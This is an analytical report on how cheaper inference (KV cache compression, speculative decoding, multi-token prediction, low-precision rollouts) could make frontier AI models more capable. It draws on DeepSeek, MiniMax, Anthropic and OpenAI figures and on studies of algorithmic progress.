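DeepSeek shrank the cache further in V4.1-Flash, which it began serving in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives deployment cost as the reason. Agents, models that work on a task over many steps with tools, read far more text than they write, and their large caches take up memory and have to be moved between chips and storage. The part of V4.1-Flash's cache that covers the whole text takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed.

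The saving comes mostly from sharing the cache between layers. The model has 40 layers, but only four compute keys and values for the full text, and the others reuse them. (Every layer still keeps its own record of the last 128 tokens, which does not grow with the text.) Three of the four merge every 2 tokens into one entry and the fourth keeps an entry for each token, so there are 2.5 entries per token. An entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits, or 256 bytes, and 32 bytes of scale factors. The indexer's key adds 128 numbers at 4 bits and 4 more bytes of scales, or 68 bytes in all. This gives

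(3 × ½ + 1) × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes

A million tokens then fit in 0.9 GB. Two other changes reduce the arithmetic. The upper 20 layers compute their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so nearly all of a prompt passes through only the lower half of the network. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer. During decoding, the first of the upper layers scans the whole text and selects up to 16,384 candidate positions, and later layers search only those. As a result, each new token needs only a quarter more operations when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

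Several of these steps are approximate. For example, when a user returns to an old conversation, the software may have discarded the record of the last 128 tokens in each layer. Rebuilding it exactly would require processing 128 tokens for every layer, because each layer depends on the one below, but DeepSeek processes only 128 in total. It found hardly any loss of quality in its own tests, but warns that this shortcut and errors in selecting tokens could degrade answers in cases it has not tested.

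V4.1-Flash nevertheless scores much higher than V4-Flash:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 54.4 | 62.7 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (long computer tasks) | 7.6 | 11.8 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder, more scientific) | 7.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 | 51.8 |

V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to better tasks and training environments, so more efficient attention is not the main explanation for its improvement. On LongBench-V2, which tests models on long texts, the base model scored 45.2, about the same as V4-Flash at 44.7 and well below V4-Pro at 51.5.

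When DeepSeek extended the context limit in reinforcement learning to a million tokens, performance on very long tasks such as Terminal-Bench 3.0 continued to improve. This is the most direct sign in its reports that more efficient attention can make a model more capable, though DeepSeek gives no comparison that holds total training constant. Longer answers have diminishing returns. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and made answers about 2.5 times as long, but settings of 60 to 80 reached most of the top score with less than half the tokens.

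### MiniMax returns to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, had tried a more radical saving. In its M1 model of June 2025, seven out of eight layers used linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a cache that grows. MiniMax said M1 needed a quarter as many operations as DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens, and that M1's reinforcement learning cost only about $535,000 in chip rental. MiniMax went back to full attention, in which every token can attend to every earlier one, for its next model, M2.

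Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) also published on Hugging Face. MiniMax was still working on efficient attention, he wrote, but in a real industrial system it could not yet reliably beat full attention. One problem was that the usual benchmarks had missed a weakness. Earlier hybrid models had matched full attention on them, and only later, at larger scale, did the hybrids prove weaker on multi-step reasoning tasks. There were also engineering problems. Linear attention is more sensitive to low-precision storage, and it was not yet clear how to combine it with two standard ways of cutting serving costs, reusing the cache of a repeated prompt and speculative decoding.

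The team also experimented heavily with a hybrid in which many layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, but decided on full attention, according to *Deep Dive into MiniMax-M2* (2026). VentureBeat reports that such designs had badly damaged the model's ability to connect clues across a long document.

M2's full attention needs less memory than the original kind because its heads share 8 sets of keys and values in each layer. With 62 layers, its cache takes about 250 kB per token, or roughly 50 GB for its full context of 192,000 tokens. As Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, MiniMax combined full attention with a very sparse mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by using 9.8 billion of the model's 229.9 billion parameters for each token.

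Many readers took MiniMax's M2 post as proof that efficient attention had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a reply published within a week by a developer who was building hybrid models, argued that MiniMax had not claimed this. MiniMax soon supported his reading. In May 2026, its head of research and development posted a diagram of a new sparse attention, which readers took as a preview of the M3 model. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports from the diagram that, at a million tokens, prefill is 9.7 times as fast and decoding 15.6 times as fast. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure quality.

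The type of shortcut probably matters. A linear layer cannot recover a detail that it has dropped from its summary. DeepSeek's V3.2 keeps every token and can select a different set at each step, so a token it skips now remains available later. V4 is between the two because it selects from compressed entries. MiniMax's experience is still a good reason to doubt claims of equal quality based on standard benchmarks, including DeepSeek's.

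### Drafting tokens and checking them

Speculative decoding avoids this risk. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) at Google proposed it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and a team at DeepMind soon published much the same method. Both teams wanted to make large models run faster. Because memory traffic limits decoding, checking five tokens takes hardly longer than generating one.

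A small draft model writes several tokens one after another. The large model then processes them all in one pass, which gives its own probabilities at each position. If the draft model gave its token x a probability of q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the software does the following:

1. It accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), and moves on to the next drafted token.
2. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft. It picks a replacement at random, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q), so only tokens that the draft model had underrated are eligible.
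3. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model, whose probabilities are already available.

This rule reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly. A token can appear by acceptance, which happens with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), or min(p(x), q(x)). If p(x) is larger than q(x), the replacement step supplies the difference, because the total probability of a rejection equals the total of all such shortfalls. Suppose there are three possible tokens:

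| Token | Large model | Draft model | Appears by acceptance | Appears as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "dog" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "fox" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "cat" too often, so the software rejects a quarter of those proposals and writes "dog" instead. A bad draft model slows the process but doesn't change the probabilities of the answer, apart from small rounding differences. Some systems gain more speed by also accepting near misses, but then the probabilities are no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

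If the software accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft has γ tokens, the average number of tokens per check is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four drafted tokens, each pass through the large model yields an average of 3.36 tokens. Longer drafts add less and less. Eight drafted tokens would yield 4.33, and no draft could average more than 5. If drafting a token takes 5% as long as a pass through the large model, drafting four adds 20% to the time per pass, and generation is 3.36 / 1.2, or 2.8, times as fast. That would cut a 100,000-token chain of reasoning from 25 minutes to 9 for the 50-billion-parameter model in the first section, which writes at most 67 tokens a second for a single user without drafting. Leviathan and colleagues measured speedups of two to three times.

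The gain from speculative decoding shrinks on a busy server. The large model processes five positions to produce 3.36 tokens, which is about 49% more arithmetic per token. The extra arithmetic slows decoding once the batch is large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. In a mixture-of-experts model, the five positions may also use different experts, so the chip has more weights to read. Speculative decoding therefore helps a user waiting for a long answer more than it increases the total output of a full server.

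### Predicting several tokens at once

A model can also learn to write its own drafts. In multi-token prediction, it learns at each position to predict the next n tokens instead of only the next one:

loss = − Σₜ Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ log P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ)

After training, a developer can remove the extra predictions and use the model normally, or keep them as drafts for speculative decoding. The effect on frontier capabilities depends on whether the extra task makes the main model better.

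In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Idrissi and colleagues at Meta trained models to predict several tokens at once. They wanted the models to learn more from the same data, and treated faster decoding as an additional benefit. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two programming tests, than an equivalent model trained to predict one token at a time. Predicting four tokens at once also made generation up to three times as fast.

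The improvement in quality was uneven. Small models did worse with the extra task. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the score on MBPP rose from 40.7% to 43.1%, but HumanEval was practically unchanged at 31.6%. For ordinary language, four-token prediction lowered scores on multiple-choice tests.

DeepSeek adopted a version with one extra token for V3, and tested it on two smaller models. It removed the extra component before the tests, so the models in each pair cost the same to run:

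| Test | 16B, ordinary | 16B, with extra token | 229B, ordinary | 229B, with extra token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| Predicting text (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

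Training with multi-token prediction improved the larger model's benchmark scores only slightly, except on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, and hardly changed its ability to predict text. The technique worked well as a drafting method in DeepSeek-V3, where 85% to 90% of the second tokens were correct, which made generation 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek kept it unchanged for V4.

For V4.1-Flash, however, DeepSeek left multi-token prediction out of pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a separate drafting component called DSpark, which is trained after pretraining and doesn't affect the main model's weights. DSpark proposes five tokens at once and estimates how likely each is to be accepted. The server then checks more of them when it has spare capacity and fewer when it is busy. DeepSeek published no comparison to explain the change, but dropping multi-token prediction would be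 a strange choice if it had made the main model much better. DeepSeek uses DSpark both to answer users and to generate rollouts, the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation.

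## How can a cheaper token lead to a more capable model?

Cheaper tokens advance the frontier only if the developer uses the savings to improve its best model. The developer can have the model make more attempts in reinforcement learning, write more training text, or reason for longer before it answers. It can also move chips from serving to research, or use the extra profit to pay for larger training runs. The evidence is strongest for reinforcement learning, where generating text is itself part of training. Whether freed chips go to research and extra profit goes to training depends on the company, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic passed some of their savings on to customers.

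### How much of reinforcement learning is generation

Each step of reinforcement learning begins with a batch of rollouts, the model's own attempts, which it writes one token at a time as in serving. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed each stage at NVIDIA for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that was practising mathematics:

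| Stage of one step | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the attempts | 133.6 s | 87.0 s |
| Recomputing their probabilities | 17.9 s | 18.1 s |
| Updating the model | 31.4 s | 30.5 s |
| Everything else | 2.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Total | 185.3 s | 137.4 s |

Generation took 72% of the ordinary step here, and 66% when the starting model had no reasoning training. Other teams report similar shares. The share was often more than 60% in *SPEC-RL* (2025) and 75% to 80% in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025). *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) reports 66% to 73% for mathematics but only 56% for an office-assistant task, even though the 56% includes the time the model's tools took to run.

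If generation takes up a share g of each step and becomes r times as fast, the same chips can complete

1 / (g/r + 1 − g)

times as many steps. With a share of 80%, halving the cost of generation gives 1 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 1.67 times as many. With 56% it gives only 1.39 times. The other stages set a limit, so at a share of 80% even free generation would allow no more than five times as many steps.

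Large systems often generate and train at the same time on separate chips, and the same arithmetic applies. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), a study done mostly at Meta, used 64 of its 80 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. If 32 GPUs could generate as much as those 64, the run would need 48 GPUs instead of 80. Splitting all 80 in the new 2:1 ratio would again make the run 1.67 times as fast.

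### Faster rollouts and their effect on accuracy

Speculative decoding should not affect what the model learns, because it leaves the probabilities of the text unchanged. In Iso's experiments, the accuracy curves with and without it were indistinguishable. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 60% to 70% for the reasoning model and from 3% to 33% for the one without reasoning training. Speculation made generation 1.5 and 1.8 times as fast, respectively, and whole training steps 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast. *Beat the long tail* (2025) also reported a matching reward curve, with over 30% less time spent on rollouts.

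The saving depends on the setup. For the reasoning model, drafting five tokens at a time instead of three made generation slower than with no drafting. A simpler method, which guesses the next words from repeated phrases, took twice as long as ordinary decoding. *BubbleSpec* (2026) warns that the gain from a draft model shrinks at the large batch sizes typical of rollouts, as it does on busy servers. *Fast LLM Post-training* reports that plain speculative decoding may speed up rollouts by as little as 10% on common production setups. When Iso and colleagues ran generation and training on separate chips, drafting made steps only 1.24 times as fast, because much of the generation already overlapped with training.

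Reinforcement learning also allows a saving that ordinary serving does not, because training repeats the same problems many times. *SPEC-RL* uses the model's earlier attempts as drafts and keeps the parts that the updated model still accepts. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this cut rollout time from 768 to 306 seconds per step.

Lower precision is riskier because it changes the probabilities. The 8-bit model that writes the attempts is no longer quite the 16-bit model that learns from them. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, also at NVIDIA, compensate by giving each token a weight in training:

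w = min(p / p₈, 2)

Here p is the probability that the 16-bit model generates the token, and p₈ is the same probability for its 8-bit copy. If p is 0.3 and p₈ is 0.2, the copy generates this token too rarely, so each occurrence counts 1.5 times. With this correction, an 8-billion-parameter model generated rollouts up to 44% faster and learned about as well as in 16 bits. Accuracy was noticeably lower without the correction. Most of the speedup came from the 8-bit KV cache, because the chips had been running out of memory during long rollouts.

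The correction was not enough for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Small rounding differences can send a token to one expert during generation and another during training, and these mismatches built up until the run crashed around step 700. When the team also used 8 bits for training, the model kept pace with the 16-bit run and solved 55% to 60% of the AIME problems. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which matching the precision of both stages also made training more stable. A serving format can therefore move into training for stability rather than speed. Qiu and colleagues saw no significant speedup in the training stage itself. They also could not copy DeepSeek-V3's recipe of using E4M3 throughout, because some of the corrections were too large for the format and training collapsed after about 500 steps.

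### What more training steps buy

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how a model's score improves with reinforcement learning. They found that the share of problems it solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ / C)^B)

C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches. Cₘ is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to only the first half of that run had a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint (Cₘ) of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70, and the second half of the run followed it closely.

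The table shows the effect of a 1.67-fold increase in computation at different points on this curve. The last column assumes a starting score of 25%, chosen only to convert shares into percentage points.

| GPU-hours without the saving | Share of possible gain | Share with 1.67 times the computation | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 39% | 7.0 points |
| 10,909 | 50% | 70% | 8.1 points |
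| 25,000 | 80% | 91% | 4.1 points |
| 50,000 | 93% | 97% | 1.6 points |

Halving the cost of generation therefore adds several points in the middle of a run but very little near the end, where the gain is smaller than the 2-point margin of error that Khatri and colleagues give for the ceiling.

A developer near the ceiling needs to raise it, and cheaper tokens can help with that too. When Khatri's team raised the limit on each attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the ceiling rose from 61.0% to 64.5%, but the model needed 11,272 GPU-hours instead of 2,542 to make half of its gain. Larger batches also raised the ceiling to 64.5%, and a larger model raised it to 71%. All three changes require more computation per step, so cheaper generation makes them more affordable. But saving money by using lower precision can lower the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, switching the final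 layer to 32 bits during both generation and training reduced the mismatch between the two and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The switch mattered much less for the same model in the finished recipe.

The shape of the curve is not settled. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-shaped curve and a straight line, each plotted against the logarithm of computation, both fit its training runs well. If the line is straight, a 1.67-fold increase in computation adds the same number of points at any stage. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score on AIME from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, 1.67 times as much adds just under 4 points.

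Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that he had only a few data points, and that better methods have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since o1. In Khatri's comparison, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, so changing the recipe can matter more than making tokens cheaper.

This route also matters more when the reinforcement learning budget is larger. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation for pretraining, so halving its generation costs would have saved at most about 1.5% of the pretraining cost. If reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4 in July 2025, the same improvement saves 20% of their combined cost. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that reasoning training would catch up with total training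 computation and then grow with it, by about four times a year. A one-time 1.67-fold saving is equivalent to a little over four months of growth at that pace.

### Longer answers and more training text

Cheaper tokens can also be used to produce longer answers. Ord reads the o1 chart as showing that 100 times as much computation per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for every tenfold increase. Halving the cost of a token lets the model write twice as many for the same money, which would add about 9 points in this range. That is more than twice the gain from spending the same saving on reinforcement learning, though the estimate ignores the extra cost of each token in a longer text. The two uses also depend on each other, because reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of chains of thought some 30 times as long.

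But a higher score for the same money is not necessarily a new capability. A developer that wants to know what its model can do with 100 times the tokens can pay for a few hundred long answers, whatever they cost. Lower costs mainly affect whether it can offer such answers to customers. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the total cost was about a third as much. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models, which tend to be more brittle, but even if its estimate is right, a falling price for last year's results is an access effect.

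Cheaper tokens could advance the frontier by making it affordable to train models on longer, harder tasks. Epoch AI imagines that the first AI system able to replicate a complex piece of web software costs $50,000 per task. A laboratory could easily pay that once for a demonstration, but reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Khatri's standard batch had 768, with 16 for each of 48 problems. At $50,000 per attempt, a single update of the model would cost $38 million. If the cost per attempt fell to $500, as it would after two years at Epoch AI's fastest rate, the update would cost about $384,000. These prices are hypothetical, and a developer could use smaller batches.

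The cost of tokens seems to matter less for ordinary synthetic text. Before reinforcement learning, Khatri's team trained its model on about 32 billion tokens of reasoning in roughly four passes, which implies about 8 billion distinct tokens. Generating those would cost under $10,000 at the $1.20 per million output tokens that OpenAI has charged for its small GPT-5.6 Luna model since July 2026. A trillion tokens, or a few percent of a frontier model's pretraining data, would cost $1.2 million. Discarding nine out of ten answers would raise that to $12 million, which a large laboratory could still afford. The difficulty is getting text that teaches the strongest model something new. Epoch AI's example of training on generated text is distillation, which teaches smaller models rather than the strongest one.

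### Amodei's reinvestment argument

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies put their savings into better models. DeepSeek had just come close to leading American models at a much lower cost, and many people took this to mean that AI would need fewer chips.

Amodei observes that larger training runs reliably give better results. In his example, a $10 million run might solve 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million run 60%. An innovation that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% result to $5 million. A smarter model is worth so much that the company spends the full $10 million or more instead of keeping the savings. On his numbers, $10 million would then train a model that solves about 46% of the tasks. He concludes that the savings are "entirely devoted to training smarter models, limited only by the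 company's financial resources."

The argument is about cheaper training. Amodei adds that better training methods also make models cheaper to run, and points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored GPT-4 on nearly all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. In that example the benefit goes from training to serving. Extending the argument to savings in serving requires further assumptions:

- The company can move chips or money from serving to training. Anthropic runs its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, so this is plausible at least there.
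- More computation still makes the model better. Khatri's curves suggest that this isn't true for long within one reinforcement learning run, so the developer has to have harder tasks, longer attempts or a larger model to spend it on.
- A lack of money or chips is what limits training. If a company is short of ideas, data or good training tasks, extra chips will help less.
- Competitors do not force the company to give the saving to its customers. Amodei's argument leaves out price competition, which had become intense by 2026.

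He also had a stake in the conclusion. The essay argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and that argument would be weaker if efficiency reduced the need for chips.

### What Anthropic did with the money

Spending since then supports Amodei's prediction that companies would spend more on training as it became more efficient. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But companies might also have spent more without any efficiency gains, so rising budgets alone do not show that savings paid for the increase.

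Anthropic spent 88 cents of every dollar it earned on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 15 cents a year later. At the old ratio, serving would have cost $14.3 billion in 2026 instead of $2.4 billion. The difference of about $12 billion is twice what the company spent on computing for research. Cheaper serving could therefore have been essential to paying for training out of revenue, but no public figures show how much of the fall in the ratio came from cheaper serving. Revenue had grown 14-fold, and customers may have paid more per unit of computation for better models. Anthropic was also short of chips, which Tom's Hardware thinks held down its serving costs.

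Anthropic did not spend all of its savings on research. It said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company also made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in April to June 2026.

Investors were a much larger source of money than profits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it did not need savings on serving to pay for its next training run. But investors presumably gave it the money because they expect large profits, which depend on serving costs. Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of future computing. Its five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than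 twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026, so it will depend much more on revenue later.

Chips are a more immediate limit than money for a company in this position, so Amodei's phrase about financial resources no longer fits. A shortage of chips makes efficiency more valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that research gets the benefit. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving and said demand exceeded its capacity. If it had halved its serving costs and given all the freed capacity to research, its research computing budget would have grown by about 20%. It could instead have used those chips to serve waiting customers and earned several billion dollars in revenue.

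### OpenAI's savings in the summer of 2026

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*, OpenAI engineers told colleagues in June 2026 that they had cut the cost of running models by more than half. OpenAI applied the improvements to people who use ChatGPT without an account, and then needed only a few hundred GPUs to serve them. The report relies on one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, and the methods and the earlier number of GPUs are unknown.

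If 300 GPUs remained, halving the cost had freed at least 300 more. Those freed GPUs could complete a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the length of Khatri's longest, in two weeks. But that run trained a small model, and xAI used 200,000 GPUs for Grok 4. OpenAI would gain far more if the same methods worked for all of ChatGPT, but they may not, because guests get only a few of its features. The Decoder lists better models, larger services, faster answers and higher margins as possible uses of the freed chips, but there is no report of which OpenAI chose.

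OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) describes how the company used GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, to make its own systems cheaper to run. Sol rewrote production kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chips. Together with Sol's other kernel work, this lowered total serving costs by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model for speculative decoding, and the resulting changes made token generation over 15% more efficient. It also helped spread requests more evenly across the hardware, which OpenAI says reduced costs "dramatically", without giving a number. These are OpenAI's own figures, and outsiders have not checked them.

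The next day OpenAI lowered its prices, saying that it was passing the gains on to customers:

| Model | Price per million output tokens before | After 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest | $6 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model | $15 | $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest | unchanged | unchanged |

The two savings with published figures cannot explain the largest price cut. If they are independent and apply equally to all three models, the cost per token falls to 0.8 / 1.15, or about 70% of its previous level. That would cover the 20% cut for Terra but not the 80% cut for Luna. The rest of Luna's cut must have come from savings without published figures, such as the better distribution of requests, or from a lower margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and notes that the cut came three weeks after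 the launch, while such cuts usually take months.

The visible savings therefore went mostly to users of the weaker models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna performs about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, which is an access effect. Sol's customers got an optional fast mode, up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, but the model's abilities didn't change. By leaving Sol's price alone, OpenAI kept whatever it had saved on running its strongest model. It could have used this money for training, more serving capacity or profit, but doesn't say which in either post. It does describe the main aim of its inference work as serving more tokens with the same hardware.

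In this case a frontier model made serving cheaper, rather than the other way round. OpenAI expects the gains to compound as better models find further savings. The savings could also help train the next model, since faster kernels and a better draft model would speed up rollouts as well as answers to customers. OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses them in training.

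## What do measurements of algorithmic progress show?

OpenAI and Anthropic each report savings at a single company over a short period, but researchers have also tried to measure efficiency gains across the whole field. Some studies estimate how much the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen, which can show how much techniques that came from serving contributed to building better models. Others track the price of running a model that reaches a given score, which mainly shows how fast existing capabilities get cheaper.

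### Compute-equivalent gains

Studies of training use a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach some level of loss and a new one needs 10¹⁹, the new method has a gain of 10. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of the budget, because an innovation can save more in a large model than in a small one:

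f(C) = C / C′

C is the computation that the old method uses, and C′ is what the new one needs for the same result.

The paper tries to explain an estimate from 2024, when Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others analysed hundreds of published language models and concluded that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over about a decade, developers had also increased the computation they used by roughly a factor of 10 million. The models trained with the most computation also tended to use the best methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

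### Taking the 22,000-fold gain apart

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, trained small models and changed one component at a time (ablation). They replaced a modern activation function, position encoding, normalisation method, learning-rate schedule or optimiser with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. The learning-rate schedule made almost no difference, and even the modern normalisation method and optimiser each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

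They also compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard for language before transformers appeared in 2017. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements evidently overlap. Estimates from other papers add a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, about 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76, which is 290 times smaller than Ho's estimate.

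Most of the missing gain appeared when the team trained both kinds of network at several sizes. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can avoid. What remained fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two curves equal shows how many times more computation the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with budget C:

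gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with four components reverted to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so those later improvements save about the same proportion at any size.

The other gain that grows with the budget comes from dividing it better between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that most extra computation should go into larger models. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow equally. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give these designs:

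| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (2020) | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.8 billion | 373 billion |

The Chinchilla design needs 3.7 times less computation to match the Kaplan design. It also takes about a ninth of the operations per token to run, so a finding about training made serving cheaper.

The table below shows the extrapolated gains at that budget, which is roughly the level of notable models in 2023. Because the factors multiply, the last column gives each factor's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

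| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

A 3,360-fold gain spread evenly over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, and a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

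Mixture-of-experts is the only technique on this list that earlier sections covered, and the team did not test it. Its factor of 2, even without the reduction for overlap, accounts for less than a tenth of the logarithmic gain. That factor may be too low, since Tian and colleagues predicted more than a sevenfold saving at 10²² operations for a very sparse model. A factor of 7 would raise its share to about a fifth, still far below the transformer's.

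The transformer brought the largest gain in training efficiency, but it also introduced the KV cache, which makes long texts expensive to serve. An LSTM needs no such cache because it carries a summary of fixed size from one word to the next. Multi-query and latent attention later reduced the cost of the transformer's cache.

### A long extrapolation, and what it omits

The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, with 40 training tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, the largest took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend by a factor of about 65,000 in compute. Over that range, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total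 gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes Ho's 22,000, so the two estimates may not disagree. If they do, better data, better tokenisers and many small innovations could explain the difference. In all these variations, the transformer and the better use of data accounted for most of the gain. But few researchers have studied how to tune LSTMs at large scale, and better tuning could narrow their gap with transformers.

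Counting training operations also leaves out much of the progress attributed to pressure to cut serving costs. FlashAttention saves time without changing the number of operations. Speculative decoding and a smaller KV cache save nothing in ordinary pretraining, because the model doesn't generate text. Serving techniques therefore account for a small share of the study's total partly because of how it measures progress.

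The study's breakdown omits reinforcement learning because it covers innovations only through 2023 and measures how well a model predicts text. Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though reasoning models cost much more to run. Cheaper generation most plausibly improves frontier models through reinforcement learning, so the best available breakdown of training gains ends just before the period most relevant to this report.

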